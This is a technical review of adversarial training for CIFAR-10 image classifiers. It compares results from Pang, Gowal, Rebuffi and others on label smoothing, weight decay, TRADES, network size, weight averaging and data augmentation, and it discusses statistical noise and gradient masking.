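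Robustness gains from label smoothing are suspect because smoothing can cause gradient masking. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, argue that it flattens the loss around the training images, leaving the attack with weak gradients to follow. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack that began from a large random offset. Increasing the smoothing alone raised its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 0% to about 75%, but almost all of that gain was illusory. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise concludes that smoothing provides no real or stable robustness, since larger attack steps, restarts and different starting points defeat it.

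Naseer and colleagues found that label smoothing caused much less gradient masking when they trained with ten attack steps, as Pang and colleagues did. Pang and colleagues also attacked their smoothed ResNet-18 models with 1,000-step PGD and ten restarts. Smoothing of 0.2 still raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points when the attack used cross-entropy, and by 0.35 points when it used the difference between logits. The gain was 0.2 points against an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. Moderate smoothing combined with a multi-step training attack therefore probably improves robust accuracy, but by less than a point.

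In the notes to their published code, Pang and colleagues rate early stopping of training and weight decay as critical. They rate label smoothing, smooth activation functions, the batch-normalisation mode and early-stopped attacks as useful, and warmup, batch size and the optimiser as insignificant. However, early-stopped attacks are useful only to someone willing to give up about two points of robustness, and batch size is insignificant only if the learning rate changes with it. The choice of optimiser is insignificant among versions of SGD, but Adam is an exception.

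### Combining the changes

The modest gains from individual settings were only partly additive. On the WRN-34-10, label smoothing of 0.1 added 0.55 points under AutoAttack, and Softplus, a smooth activation function, added 0.51. Together they added 0.82 points, less than the 1.06-point sum of their separate gains. With label smoothing of 0.2, the score was slightly lower with Softplus (52.91%) than without it (53.00%). On the wider WRN-34-20, the best combination improved on the default by only 0.4 points.

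These shortfalls are too small to establish an interaction from single runs. Pang and colleagues did repeated runs only for their final TRADES models, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.24 points. If the PGD runs varied as much, an interaction estimated from four of them would have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points, so a shortfall of 0.24 could easily be chance.

The evidence on batch normalisation is somewhat stronger. Using its evaluation mode reduced AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points on its own, and by 0.8 points in a network that already had Softplus and label smoothing, at both levels of smoothing. The baseline recipe that Pang and colleagues recommend nevertheless uses evaluation mode and lists label smoothing and smooth activation as optional extras. With all three changes, the network scored 52.21%, practically the same as the default with none of them.

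"Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" varied weight decay only with its other changes switched off, so the interactions between them are mostly unknown. Its activation function experiments do show one interaction, since several functions performed much worse at a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and needed 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead.

### TRADES with stronger weight decay

In their conference slides, Pang and colleagues compare three papers that seemed to contradict one another on whether TRADES is better than plain PGD training, and that used different weight decay settings. Zhang and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both methods and found TRADES better. Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴ for PGD training and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for TRADES, and found PGD training better. Gowal and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴ for both and found TRADES better.

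Runs in a single codebase produce the same reversals. These are the AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10 networks at 8/255, all with batch normalisation in training mode:

| Training loss | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES leads PGD training in robust accuracy by 2.2 points at the weaker value and 1.6 at the stronger. If only PGD training gets the stronger value, PGD training leads by 1.3 points. Weight decay is enough to explain why Rice and colleagues ranked the methods differently, although Mądry's lack of early stopping also contributed to the original TRADES result. At the stronger weight decay, TRADES has a clean accuracy of 84.04%, two points below PGD training's, so part of its lead may come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy rather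 than a better loss.

Pang and colleagues then entered their retrained TRADES model in the AutoAttack leaderboard's comparison of CIFAR-10 models without extra training data. With evaluation-mode batch normalisation and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a WRN-34-10 averaged 53.94 ± 0.10% robust accuracy over five seeds. This returned TRADES, a loss function from 2019, to first place without any new algorithm. The previous best was 53.74%, from a newer method by the same group that used a network twice as wide.

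The 0.2-point lead amounts to only 20 images out of 10,000. The five seeds show how much TRADES varies, but the rival score comes from a single released network, which might have done better or worse with another seed, so the two are best regarded as tied. On a network the same size as the rival's, TRADES scored 54.39%, a clearer lead of 0.65 points, but from one run. The new ranking shows that the newer methods' apparent progress over TRADES was no larger than the effect of one neglected setting. It doesn't show that TRADES is the best of these losses, because the competing methods kept their original settings and retuning could have improved some of them too.

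How much TRADES itself improved depends on which version counts as the original. Zhang and colleagues worked with a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, and their code repository includes the trained network. Three results at that budget are comparable:

| TRADES network, WRN-34-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Released by Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Rerun by Pang and colleagues, weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.17% | 51.85% |
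| Retrained, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴, five seeds | 85.45 ± 0.09% | 54.28 ± 0.24% |

The retrained networks beat the rerun by 2.4 points but the released network by only 1.2, so half of the improvement comes from the rerun being worse than the original. Pang and colleagues write that the new weight decay adds about 4 points under AutoAttack, but only the WRN-34-20 gained that much, rising from 50.59% to 54.39%. The four comparisons on the WRN-34-10 show gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points.

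If single runs vary by about 0.24 points, the rerun's deficit of 1.2 points is too large to attribute to chance. The training schedule is a likelier cause. The paper describes weight decay as the only difference between the retrained model and the original TRADES, but according to the notes to the code, the retrained model trained for 110 epochs, whereas Zhang's code stops after 76. The rerun combined the old, weaker weight decay with the longer schedule, which probably hurt it because a network with weak weight decay overfits sooner. Separating the two effects would require training with the new weight decay on the old schedule.

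Single runs at this budget also don't measure small effects reliably. Evaluation-mode batch normalisation appeared to add 1.1 points to TRADES at 0.031, but it made no difference at 8/255, an almost identical budget. The run behind the 1.1-point gain scored 54.64%, 0.36 points above the five-seed average.

### Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10

Pang and colleagues used PGD-10 scores to choose one checkpoint per run, which saved a great deal of computation because they then had to run AutoAttack only on that checkpoint. But if gradient masking inflates the PGD-10 score at some point in training, this rule will tend to pick a checkpoint from that period.

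Gradient masking can occur with TRADES. Li and colleagues saw it begin abruptly around epoch 102 in one CIFAR-100 run, and they saw other runs recover from it without intervention. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, the values that Pang and colleagues also used, all ten runs were masked when β was 3. One of ten was masked when β was 6, the highest value that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. At β = 3, either lowering the learning rate to 0.01 or raising the batch size to 512 eliminated the masking.

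Selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 probably did not lead to masked checkpoints in the retrained TRADES results. Gradient masking is less common on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, and a masked checkpoint's accuracy would have dropped sharply under AutoAttack. There is no sign of such a drop in the five seeds, which are within a few tenths of a point of one another. At worst, PGD-10 selection probably missed a slightly better checkpoint for these networks. The batch-size results are less certain because Pang and colleagues report them only under PGD-10.

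They also appear to have chosen checkpoints on the test images, as Rice and colleagues did for their main results. Rice and colleagues found that this biased the results by about 0.2 points for a ResNet-18, as much as the retrained model's lead on the leaderboard. The bias matters far less for the weight decay comparison, because the differences there are many times larger and every run benefited from the same selection rule.

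### Settings beyond CIFAR-10

All of these experiments used CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to other datasets. The best value for weight decay clearly does not. Ghiasi and colleagues searched for it on six datasets, choosing checkpoints on a held-out tenth of the training images. The best values included 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ for CIFAR-10, 5 × 10⁻⁴ for CIFAR-100, 2.1 × 10⁻³ for Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes) and 5 × 10⁻³ for a collection of flower photographs. For the house numbers of SVHN, the best value was 5 × 10⁻⁷, ten thousand times smaller than for the flowers. The network type also varied between some of these datasets, which may account for some of the spread.

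Searching over one setting doesn't guarantee a strong baseline either. Ghiasi and colleagues' plain PGD network had 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the best weight decay they found, which is lower than the 46.43% that Pang and colleagues got with their worst. Ghiasi and colleagues used a shallower network, a smooth learning-rate schedule, fewer attack steps during training and 10% fewer training images, and any of these could have contributed. Their proposed method, which adjusts weight decay throughout training, raised accuracy to 50.03%, a large gain over their own baseline but still below the 52.19% that plain PGD training reached with Pang and colleagues' recipe.

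A full search over settings takes a lot of compute. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tested 19,208 configurations of three networks, using about 50,000 hours of GPU time. They found that the best settings for ordinary and adversarial training can differ, so a recipe that uses both in sequence needs separate tuning for each. Tuning them separately reduced error by up to 80% on clean images and up to 43% on adversarial images.

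Mendes and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed for such searches by testing settings with a faster form of adversarial training, because its results correlate strongly with those of the slower methods. These tests can mislead when a setting interacts with the training attack. Label smoothing, for example, caused severe gradient masking only with single-step training.

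## DeepMind's study of more than 150 models

Pang and colleagues focused on settings that most researchers barely mention in their papers. In the same month, October 2020, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a broader study that also varied the loss, network size, weight averaging and training images. They wanted to know how far adversarial training could go without a fundamentally new technique. Their baseline network had 50.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A larger network trained with their combined recipe reached 56.82% without extra images. No single ingredient had added much more than two points by itself.

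### How they compared the variants

The baseline was a WRN-28-10 trained with plain PGD, using ten attack steps per image. It trained for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The learning rate began at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Most experiments changed one of these choices. Gowal and colleagues also repeated most of them with 500,000 photographs added to the training set.

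Gowal and colleagues avoided a weakness in the studies by Rice and Pang, which had used the test images to choose checkpoints. During each run, they measured accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 validation images, separate from the training and test sets, and kept the best checkpoint. They then attacked that checkpoint on the full test set with parts of AutoAttack and with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. Under this combination, Rice's released network had 53.38% accuracy, against 53.42% on the AutoAttack leaderboard, so the study's results are comparable with the leaderboard's.

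They trained the baseline ten times and reported the average, 50.80 ± 0.23%. For every other setting they trained two networks and reported the one with the higher validation score, which slightly favours the variants. If 0.23 is the standard deviation between runs, always choosing the network with the higher test score would inflate the result by an average of 0.23/√π, or 0.13 points. But validation scores from 1,024 images have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so choosing by validation score will often select the worse of two similar networks, and the actual bias is probably below 0.1 points.

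Chance is a larger problem than this bias. Label smoothing seems to have had no consistent effect, so its results give a rough idea of how much robust accuracy varies by chance. Five smoothing strengths between 0.01 and 0.2 gave robust accuracies from 50.26% to 51.25%, with no clear trend. Their average was 50.84%, almost exactly the baseline's, and their standard deviation was 0.40 points. If smoothing did nothing here, a typical entry in the study's tables could be off by about that much. The study also didn't reproduce the gain of 0.5 to 0.8 points that Pang and colleagues got from smoothing. A strength of 0.1 lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 points, and 0.2 raised it by 0.45.

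Clean accuracy varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.20 points across the ten baseline runs. The standard deviation fell to 0.25 points in runs trained with extra images, so those runs are better evidence of how much an ingredient lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

### Three losses under equal conditions

Gowal and colleagues trained models with plain PGD, TRADES and MART (the loss that treats misclassified examples differently), using the same network, weight decay, schedule and stopping rule for each.

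| Training loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES beat PGD training in robust accuracy by 1.11 points without extra images and by 1.04 with them. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was similar in both settings and close to the 1.6 points in Pang's experiments at the same weight decay. However, TRADES lost more than two points of clean accuracy in both settings.

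Gowal and colleagues present this as a correction to Rice and colleagues and stress that TRADES has to be combined with early stopping. But PGD training was also ahead when Rice and colleagues compared early-stopped networks, so the unequal weight decay in that comparison better explains the reversal.

Without extra images, MART matched TRADES in robust accuracy but lost more clean accuracy, and it did not improve on plain PGD training once extra images were added. It also tended to mask gradients. The MART network mentioned earlier, which lost ten points under stronger attacks, was a WRN-70-16 trained with extra images. Because the stopping rule relies on PGD, masking may also lead it to keep the wrong checkpoint, so MART's scores could understate how well the loss can perform. Gowal and colleagues recommend using strong attacks on the validation images too.

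Part of the difference between TRADES and PGD training comes from the different balances they strike between clean and robust accuracy. Training against a larger perturbation budget than the one used for testing also changes this balance. Gowal and colleagues increased the training budget by 10% and 20% while keeping the test budget at 8/255.

| Training budget | PGD, robust | TRADES, robust | PGD, extra images | TRADES, extra images |
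|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.80% | 51.91% | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 52.80% | 58.72% | 59.21% |
| 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 52.50% | 58.77% | 58.64% |

Plain PGD training and TRADES both improved in robust accuracy at a larger perturbation budget. With each method at its best of the three budgets, TRADES led by 0.99 points without extra images and 0.68 with them. Tuning the budget only for PGD training would hide this advantage, because PGD training at 9.6/255 came within 0.1 points of standard TRADES, with slightly higher clean accuracy (83.60% against 82.74%).

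### The attack used in training

An adversarial training step uses one loss to find the perturbation and one to update the weights, and the two can differ. Gowal and colleagues paired each of two losses for the update (PGD training's and TRADES's) with each of three for finding the perturbation: cross-entropy, the KL divergence that TRADES normally uses, and the margin loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one.

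Using the margin loss in the training attack can make a network look more robust than it is. With plain PGD training, the network had 54.72% accuracy under a 40-step attack that also used the margin loss, 0.85 points above the baseline. Its accuracy fell to 48.79% under the full set of attacks, two points below the baseline. With extra images, the drop between the two evaluations grew to 6.35 points. TRADES with a margin attack had a milder form of the same masking.

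Without extra images, the TRADES update with a cross-entropy attack scored 52.76%, the best of the six combinations. With extra images, it scored 58.98%, below the 59.45% of ordinary TRADES. The study's combined recipe kept the usual KL attack.

The number of attack steps mattered more than the choice between PGD training and TRADES, at least up to ten steps.

| Attack steps in training | Clean | Robust |
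|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% |
| 10 (baseline) | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% |

Papers that train with different numbers of steps therefore have another uncontrolled difference between them. Going from ten steps to sixteen gained 0.51 points, and 0.46 with extra images. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so sixteen steps take about 55% more computation than ten. Gowal and colleagues stayed at ten. (Their text credits the move from four steps to eight with 2.59 points, but the table implies 2.14.)

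### Larger networks

Earlier work had found that bigger networks were more robust, but according to Gowal and colleagues, nobody had varied depth and width together in a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained twelve Wide ResNets. Each table cell gives robust accuracy first without extra images, then with them.

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
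| 34 layers | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 layers | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 layers | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network's robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher than the smallest's without extra images and 2.7 points higher with them. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 87.22% compared with 84.85% without extra images. TRADES, by contrast, gained robustness partly by giving up clean accuracy.

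Adding depth improved robustness more than adding width at a similar model size and training time. The number of weights grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width, so WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 are about the same size. Both took about five hours to train, compared with an hour and a half for the baseline. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was more robust by 0.96 points without extra images and by 0.66 points with them.

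Individual results are less reliable than these trends. At 34 layers without extra images, increasing the width from 10 to 15 gained nothing, while increasing it from 15 to 20 gained 1.79 points. At 28 layers the pattern was reversed. There is no obvious reason for a real effect to behave this way, and noise of a few tenths of a point in each result would produce it.

This matters for WRN-34-20, the network in the combined recipe. Its measured gain over the baseline is 2.11 points, but a fit to all twelve cells, in which depth and width each contribute a fixed amount, puts the gain at about 1.6 points. Rice's released network of the same shape, trained with nearly the same settings, reached 53.38% accuracy under the same attacks, which would make the gain 2.6 points. The effect of increasing the network's size from 36 million to 186 million parameters is probably between 1.6 and 2.6 points.

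### Weight averaging

Weight averaging was already common in ordinary training, but Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier study of its effect on robustness. Chen and colleagues had reported similar gains shortly before, in the smoothing paper mentioned earlier. The average reaches back roughly 1/(1 − τ) training steps, where τ is the decay rate.

| Decay rate τ | Steps averaged | Robust | Robust, extra images |
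|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.975 | 40 | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Without extra training images, averaging the model's weights over short periods had no effect, while longer averages improved robustness by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Three neighbouring settings gave similar results at the top of the range, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It is at least as large as the gain from TRADES and requires only one extra copy of the weights and very little computation.

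The text reports an improvement of 1.41 points, which corresponds to τ = 0.999. The best result in the table is 1.51 points, at τ = 0.9975. The combined recipe used τ = 0.995, which gained 1.30 points. Each difference matters little by itself, but anyone adding up several gains to attribute an improvement has to choose one of these three figures.

With extra images, the best setting gained only 0.73 points, and the longest average lost 1.25. The smaller number of training steps may explain this. Runs with extra images used batches of 1,024 and took 19,500 steps, compared with 78,000 for the baseline, so an average over 1,000 steps covered about 5% of training instead of 1.3%. That average would have included many older, less trained versions of the network.

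Averaging also made it easier to choose a good checkpoint. The averaged network stayed near its peak robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, so a stopping rule based on a small validation sample was less likely to miss the best weights. Some of the measured gain may come from choosing checkpoints more reliably. The averaged network also reached about 50% accuracy under the 40-step attack early in training, long before the learning rate dropped. This might be because averaging damps the random movement of the weights, as a drop in the learning rate does.

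### Batch size and schedule

Batches of 512 images raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.68%. This gain is the least secure in the recipe, because batches of 256 and 1,024 gave 50.74% and 50.60%. The peak at 512 could be a real optimum, or it could come from choosing the best of several noisy results. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, moving from 128 to 512 images lowered the WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-10 by 1.1 points, even with a scaled learning rate. However, at a batch size of 512, their scaling rule gives a learning rate of 0.4 and Gowal and colleagues' rule gives 0.2, so the two groups did not test quite the same change.

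The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect than any ingredient of the final recipe. Replacing the abrupt drops with a cosine curve reduced robust accuracy from 50.80% to 47.49%, and an exponential decline gave 47.73%. Rice and colleagues had also found that smooth schedules never reached as high a peak. With extra images, the cosine curve reduced robust accuracy by only 0.54 points on the WRN-28-10, and on larger networks it worked better than abrupt drops. Researchers who tested a new method with a cosine schedule on a small network, without extra images, could easily have lost more robustness from the schedule than they gained from the method.

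Doubling the training run to 400 epochs lowered robustness by 0.64 points without extra images, and doubling the already longer run used with extra images lowered it by 1.43. These figures come from the best checkpoints, so early stopping did not fully make up for an unsuitable schedule. The learning rate drops at fixed fractions of the run, so a 400-epoch run spends 200 epochs at the highest rate before the first drop.

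### Adding up the gains

The combined recipe used TRADES, weight averaging, a batch size of 512, and SiLU, a smooth activation function, in place of the usual ReLU. It left out augmentation schemes such as AutoAugment, which had lowered robust accuracy in separate tests. The gains below are for WRN-34-20 without extra images, each measured separately against the baseline.

| Ingredient | Robust accuracy alone | Gain (points) |
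|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | 52.91% | 2.11 |
| Weight averaging, best τ | 52.31% | 1.51 |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 1.11 |
| Batch size 512 | 51.68% | 0.88 |
| SiLU | 51.40% | 0.60 |
| Sum of separate gains | | 6.21 |
| All five together | 56.82% | 6.02 |

The paper's text puts SiLU's gain without extra images at 0.8 points, but its table implies 0.60. Clean accuracy in the same row rose by 0.75, so the 0.8 may come from the wrong column. Using 0.8 would raise the sum to 6.41. Using the recipe's actual decay rate for weight averaging would instead lower it to 6.00, almost exactly the combined gain.

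On these figures, size accounts for about a third of the total, weight averaging for a quarter and TRADES for somewhat less than a fifth. Size is the only ingredient that adds much computation. The other four together account for about two thirds of the total.

The close match between 6.21 and 6.02 rules out the possibility that the ingredients all repair the same weakness and lose most of their separate gains when combined. It doesn't show that each ingredient contributes its listed gain within the full recipe. Five on-off ingredients have 32 combinations, and Gowal and colleagues measured seven: the baseline, each ingredient alone and all five together. The difference of 0.19 points is the total of 26 possible interactions, 10 of them between pairs, and large positive and negative ones could cancel. Suppose that TRADES and weight averaging overlapped by one point, and that SiLU worked one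 point better in a larger network. The sum would match just as well, but removing TRADES from the full recipe would lower robust accuracy by 0.11 points and removing SiLU would lower it by 1.60. Settling this would require removing ingredients from the full recipe one at a time, which Gowal and colleagues didn't do.

The match is also less exact than it looks. The comparison involves six noisy results and uses the baseline several times, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points if runs vary by 0.23 and about 1.0 if they vary by 0.40. The better-of-two rule also inflates the sum more than the combined result, because the sum contains five picks. At the maximum bias of 0.13 points per pick, the corrected sum would be 5.56 and the corrected combined result 5.89, and the ingredients would appear to reinforce one another slightly. The total interaction is probably small compared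 with six points, but its sign is unknown.

Other comparisons also support rough additivity. In the first version of the paper, WRN-34-20 reached 56.04% robust accuracy with a recipe that listed the same ingredients except the larger batch. The four separate gains add up to 5.33 points, and the combined gain was 5.24. The later version improved on that result by 0.78 points, close to the 0.88-point gain from the larger batch alone. If the batch size was the main change between the versions, it kept most of its effect in the full recipe, which makes its separate gain more believable than the isolated peak suggested.

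Pang's retrained TRADES network, also a WRN-34-20, lacked weight averaging, SiLU and the larger batch. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.39%, compared with 56.86% for the DeepMind network. The 2.5-point gap is slightly less than the 3.0 points that the separate gains from those three ingredients added up to, although the two groups' code and schedules also differed.

With extra images, the recipe raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 58.41% to 62.76%, a gain of 4.35 points with no change in network size. Measured separately, the gains from TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and better handling of the extra images added up to about 4.6 points.

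Still larger networks helped more when training included extra images. In the first version of the paper, replacing WRN-34-20 with WRN-70-16, which has 81 million more parameters, added only 0.39 points without extra images. With extra images, the full recipe reached 65.87% on WRN-70-16, 3.1 points more than on WRN-28-10.

The improvements over earlier records are a poor guide to what the recipe contributed. On CIFAR-100, the first version reported 30.54% without extra images, compared with a previous best of 18.95%. But the earlier network was a ResNet-18 and the new one a WRN-70-16, so the 11.6-point gap reflects both the recipe and a much larger network. On CIFAR-10, the recipe's WRN-34-20 beat the previous best network without extra images, also a WRN-34-20, by about three points over its 53.74%.

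### The conflict over weight decay

Gowal and colleagues also varied weight decay and got very different results from Pang and colleagues. All the figures below are for plain PGD training without extra images, measured under strong attacks.

| Weight decay | Gowal, WRN-28-10 | Pang, WRN-34-10 | Pang, WRN-34-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.74% | – | – |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.34% | – | – |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.72% | 46.43% | 47.58% |
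| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.80% | 52.19% | 53.26% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 50.44% | – | – |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 47.61% | – | – |

Reducing weight decay from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ changed robust accuracy by 0.08 points in the DeepMind runs and lowered it by nearly 6 in Pang's. Correcting for the better-of-two rule would raise the DeepMind figure to 0.2 at most. Removing weight decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points in the DeepMind runs, less than the fivefold reduction did in Pang's.

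Almost all of the disagreement concerns networks trained with weak weight decay. At a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the two groups' WRN-34-10 results were about one percentage point apart, at 51.18% and 52.19%. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, the DeepMind network was 4.3 points ahead, although it was smaller. The question is therefore what protected the DeepMind network, or harmed Pang's, at the weaker setting.

Network size is unlikely to be the explanation. Pang's two networks lost almost the same amount, 5.76 and 5.68 points, even though one was twice as wide and four times as large. For size to be the explanation, going from 34 layers to 28 would need to have a far larger effect than doubling the width did.

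The groups' different rules for choosing checkpoints can't explain the gap either. The checkpoint chosen for Pang's WRN-34-10 had the highest PGD-10 accuracy of its run, 49.45%, while the DeepMind network had 50.72% under a much stronger set of attacks. Early stopping protected both networks from late overfitting, so the difference must have arisen during training.

The schedules look more promising as an explanation, since weak weight decay lets a network overfit sooner. But both groups used the same batch size and kept the learning rate at 0.1 for exactly 100 epochs, so their networks had equal time to overfit before the first drop. After that, Pang's runs had five epochs at 0.01 and five at 0.001, while the DeepMind runs had 50 at each. A weakly regularised network might need the longer phase at lower learning rates to recover.

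When Pang and colleagues dropped the learning rate earlier, the networks with weak weight decay remained less robust, which suggests that overfitting at the high learning rate is not the whole cause. But the test still left only five epochs between the drops, and they published its learning curves without final AutoAttack scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the six-point gap had closed. A direct test would train Pang's network at both values of weight decay with the DeepMind schedule.

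Differences in the software might also contribute. Gowal and colleagues wrote their own code and say that image preprocessing and the initial weights may differ slightly from other implementations. They also split each batch over 32 processors, with four images on each. If batch normalisation used only those four, its statistics would have been very noisy, and that noise could have limited overfitting in place of weight decay. This is speculation, since they don't say how the processors shared those statistics.

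A weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ was the best or equal-best value in both studies, so it is still a sensible default. The robustness an older method lost by using a smaller value is much less certain. Even within the DeepMind study, using 1 × 10⁻⁴ reduced robustness by 1.01 points with extra images and by almost nothing without them.

The conflict also weakens part of the argument in Pang and colleagues' conference slides, which list DeepMind's ranking of TRADES above PGD training among the results that weight decay reconciles. In the DeepMind code, weaker decay would have lowered PGD training's score by only 0.08 points, while TRADES led by 1.11. Gowal and colleagues didn't vary weight decay with TRADES, so it is unknown whether unequal values could have reversed their ranking. The explanation is stronger for Rice's result, because Pang and colleagues built their experiments on the code Rice's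 group had released and produced the reversal there.

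## Why data augmentation failed alone and worked with weight averaging

Gowal and colleagues left stronger data augmentation out of their combined recipe because it had failed in separate tests. Augmentation changes the training images at random, so the network rarely sees the same picture twice. The mild CIFAR-10 default flips half of the images horizontally, pads each image by four pixels per side and crops it back to its original size. Gowal and colleagues tried three stronger schemes that work well in ordinary training. AutoAugment applies combinations of operations, such as rotations and colour changes, selected by an automatic search for their effect on clean accuracy. RandAugment picks such operations at random, and AugMix blends several altered copies of an image.

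| Augmentation | Clean | Robust | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (pad-and-crop) | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| AutoAugment | 86.24% | 50.37% | 56.57% |
| RandAugment | 85.01% | 47.37% | 52.48% |
| AugMix | 82.05% | 50.12% | 56.62% |

Without extra images, AutoAugment lost 0.4 points and AugMix lost 0.7, and both losses could be due to chance. But with extra images, all three schemes lost about 1.8 points or more. Gowal and colleagues ran them without weight averaging and with default settings that suited ordinary training.

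Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, another DeepMind team, got the opposite result with weight averaging. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports gains of up to three points from augmentation on the same type of network.

### Cutout, MixUp and CutMix

Rebuffi's team concentrated on methods that cover or combine images. Two of them, Cutout and MixUp, are the ones that Rice and colleagues had tried. Cutout's blank patch is by default 16 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, and MixUp uses one proportion λ for both the images and their labels:

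$$x' = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

The training code draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α usually puts λ near 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend, while a large α produces more even blends.

*CutMix* (2019) introduced a method that pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. If a 16 × 16 patch of a truck covers a quarter of a cat picture, the label becomes 75% cat and 25% truck. In adversarial training, this augmentation can come before or after the attack. Rebuffi and colleagues augment first, because pasting or covering patches afterwards would destroy part of the perturbation.

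### Why averaging might need augmentation

Their hypothesis starts from the idea that weight averaging approximates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are pooled. If a network's output is nearly linear in its weights over the range that the average covers, then

$$f\Big(x;\, \sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big) \approx \sum_i w_i\, f(x;\theta_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where each θᵢ is a snapshot of the weights during training. Averaging the weights then has the same effect as averaging the snapshots' predictions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally accurate but make mistakes on different images, so that the others can outvote a mistake made by one. Robust overfitting spoils this, because each later snapshot is worse than the one before. An augmentation that stops the decline should therefore make averaging more useful, even if it doesn't raise the accuracy of any single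 snapshot.

Rebuffi and colleagues tested data augmentation with and without weight averaging on a WRN-28-10 with SiLU activations, trained with the TRADES loss for 400 epochs in batches of 512. The averaging used a decay rate τ of 0.999, so it covered about the last 1,000 steps, or ten epochs. Without averaging, the MixUp network's robust accuracy stayed flat after the learning rate dropped, but well below the pad-and-crop network's peak. With averaging, the MixUp network's robust accuracy kept rising and overtook that of the pad-and-crop network, which slowly declined. CutMix also prevented robust overfitting, but Cutout did not.

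The next table gives robust accuracy for each augmentation on this network, under the same strong attacks as in the 2020 study. It also draws on the team's earlier preprint, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). A dash means that neither version gives the result as a number.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
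| None at all | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| Cutout | – | – | 2.05 |
| MixUp | – | 55.35% | up to 5.79 |
| AutoAugment | – | 55.68% | – |
| RandAugment | – | 55.46% | – |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | 4.97 |

With weight averaging, CutMix beats pad-and-crop by 3.06 points and MixUp beats it by 0.91. An appendix lists MixUp at 55.62%, which would make its lead 1.18 points. The order of Cutout, MixUp and CutMix in the last column fits the hypothesis, since averaging helped Cutout, which still overfits, the least.

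The first row does not fit this explanation, because a network trained on the same unaltered images in every epoch should overfit the most, yet averaging helped it more than any other. Gowal's earlier results don't fit either, since averaging helped less with extra images, which reduce overfitting, than without them. Pooling equally good snapshots is therefore probably only one way averaging helps. Averaging also damps random weight movements, which would matter most for a network that starts to overfit early.

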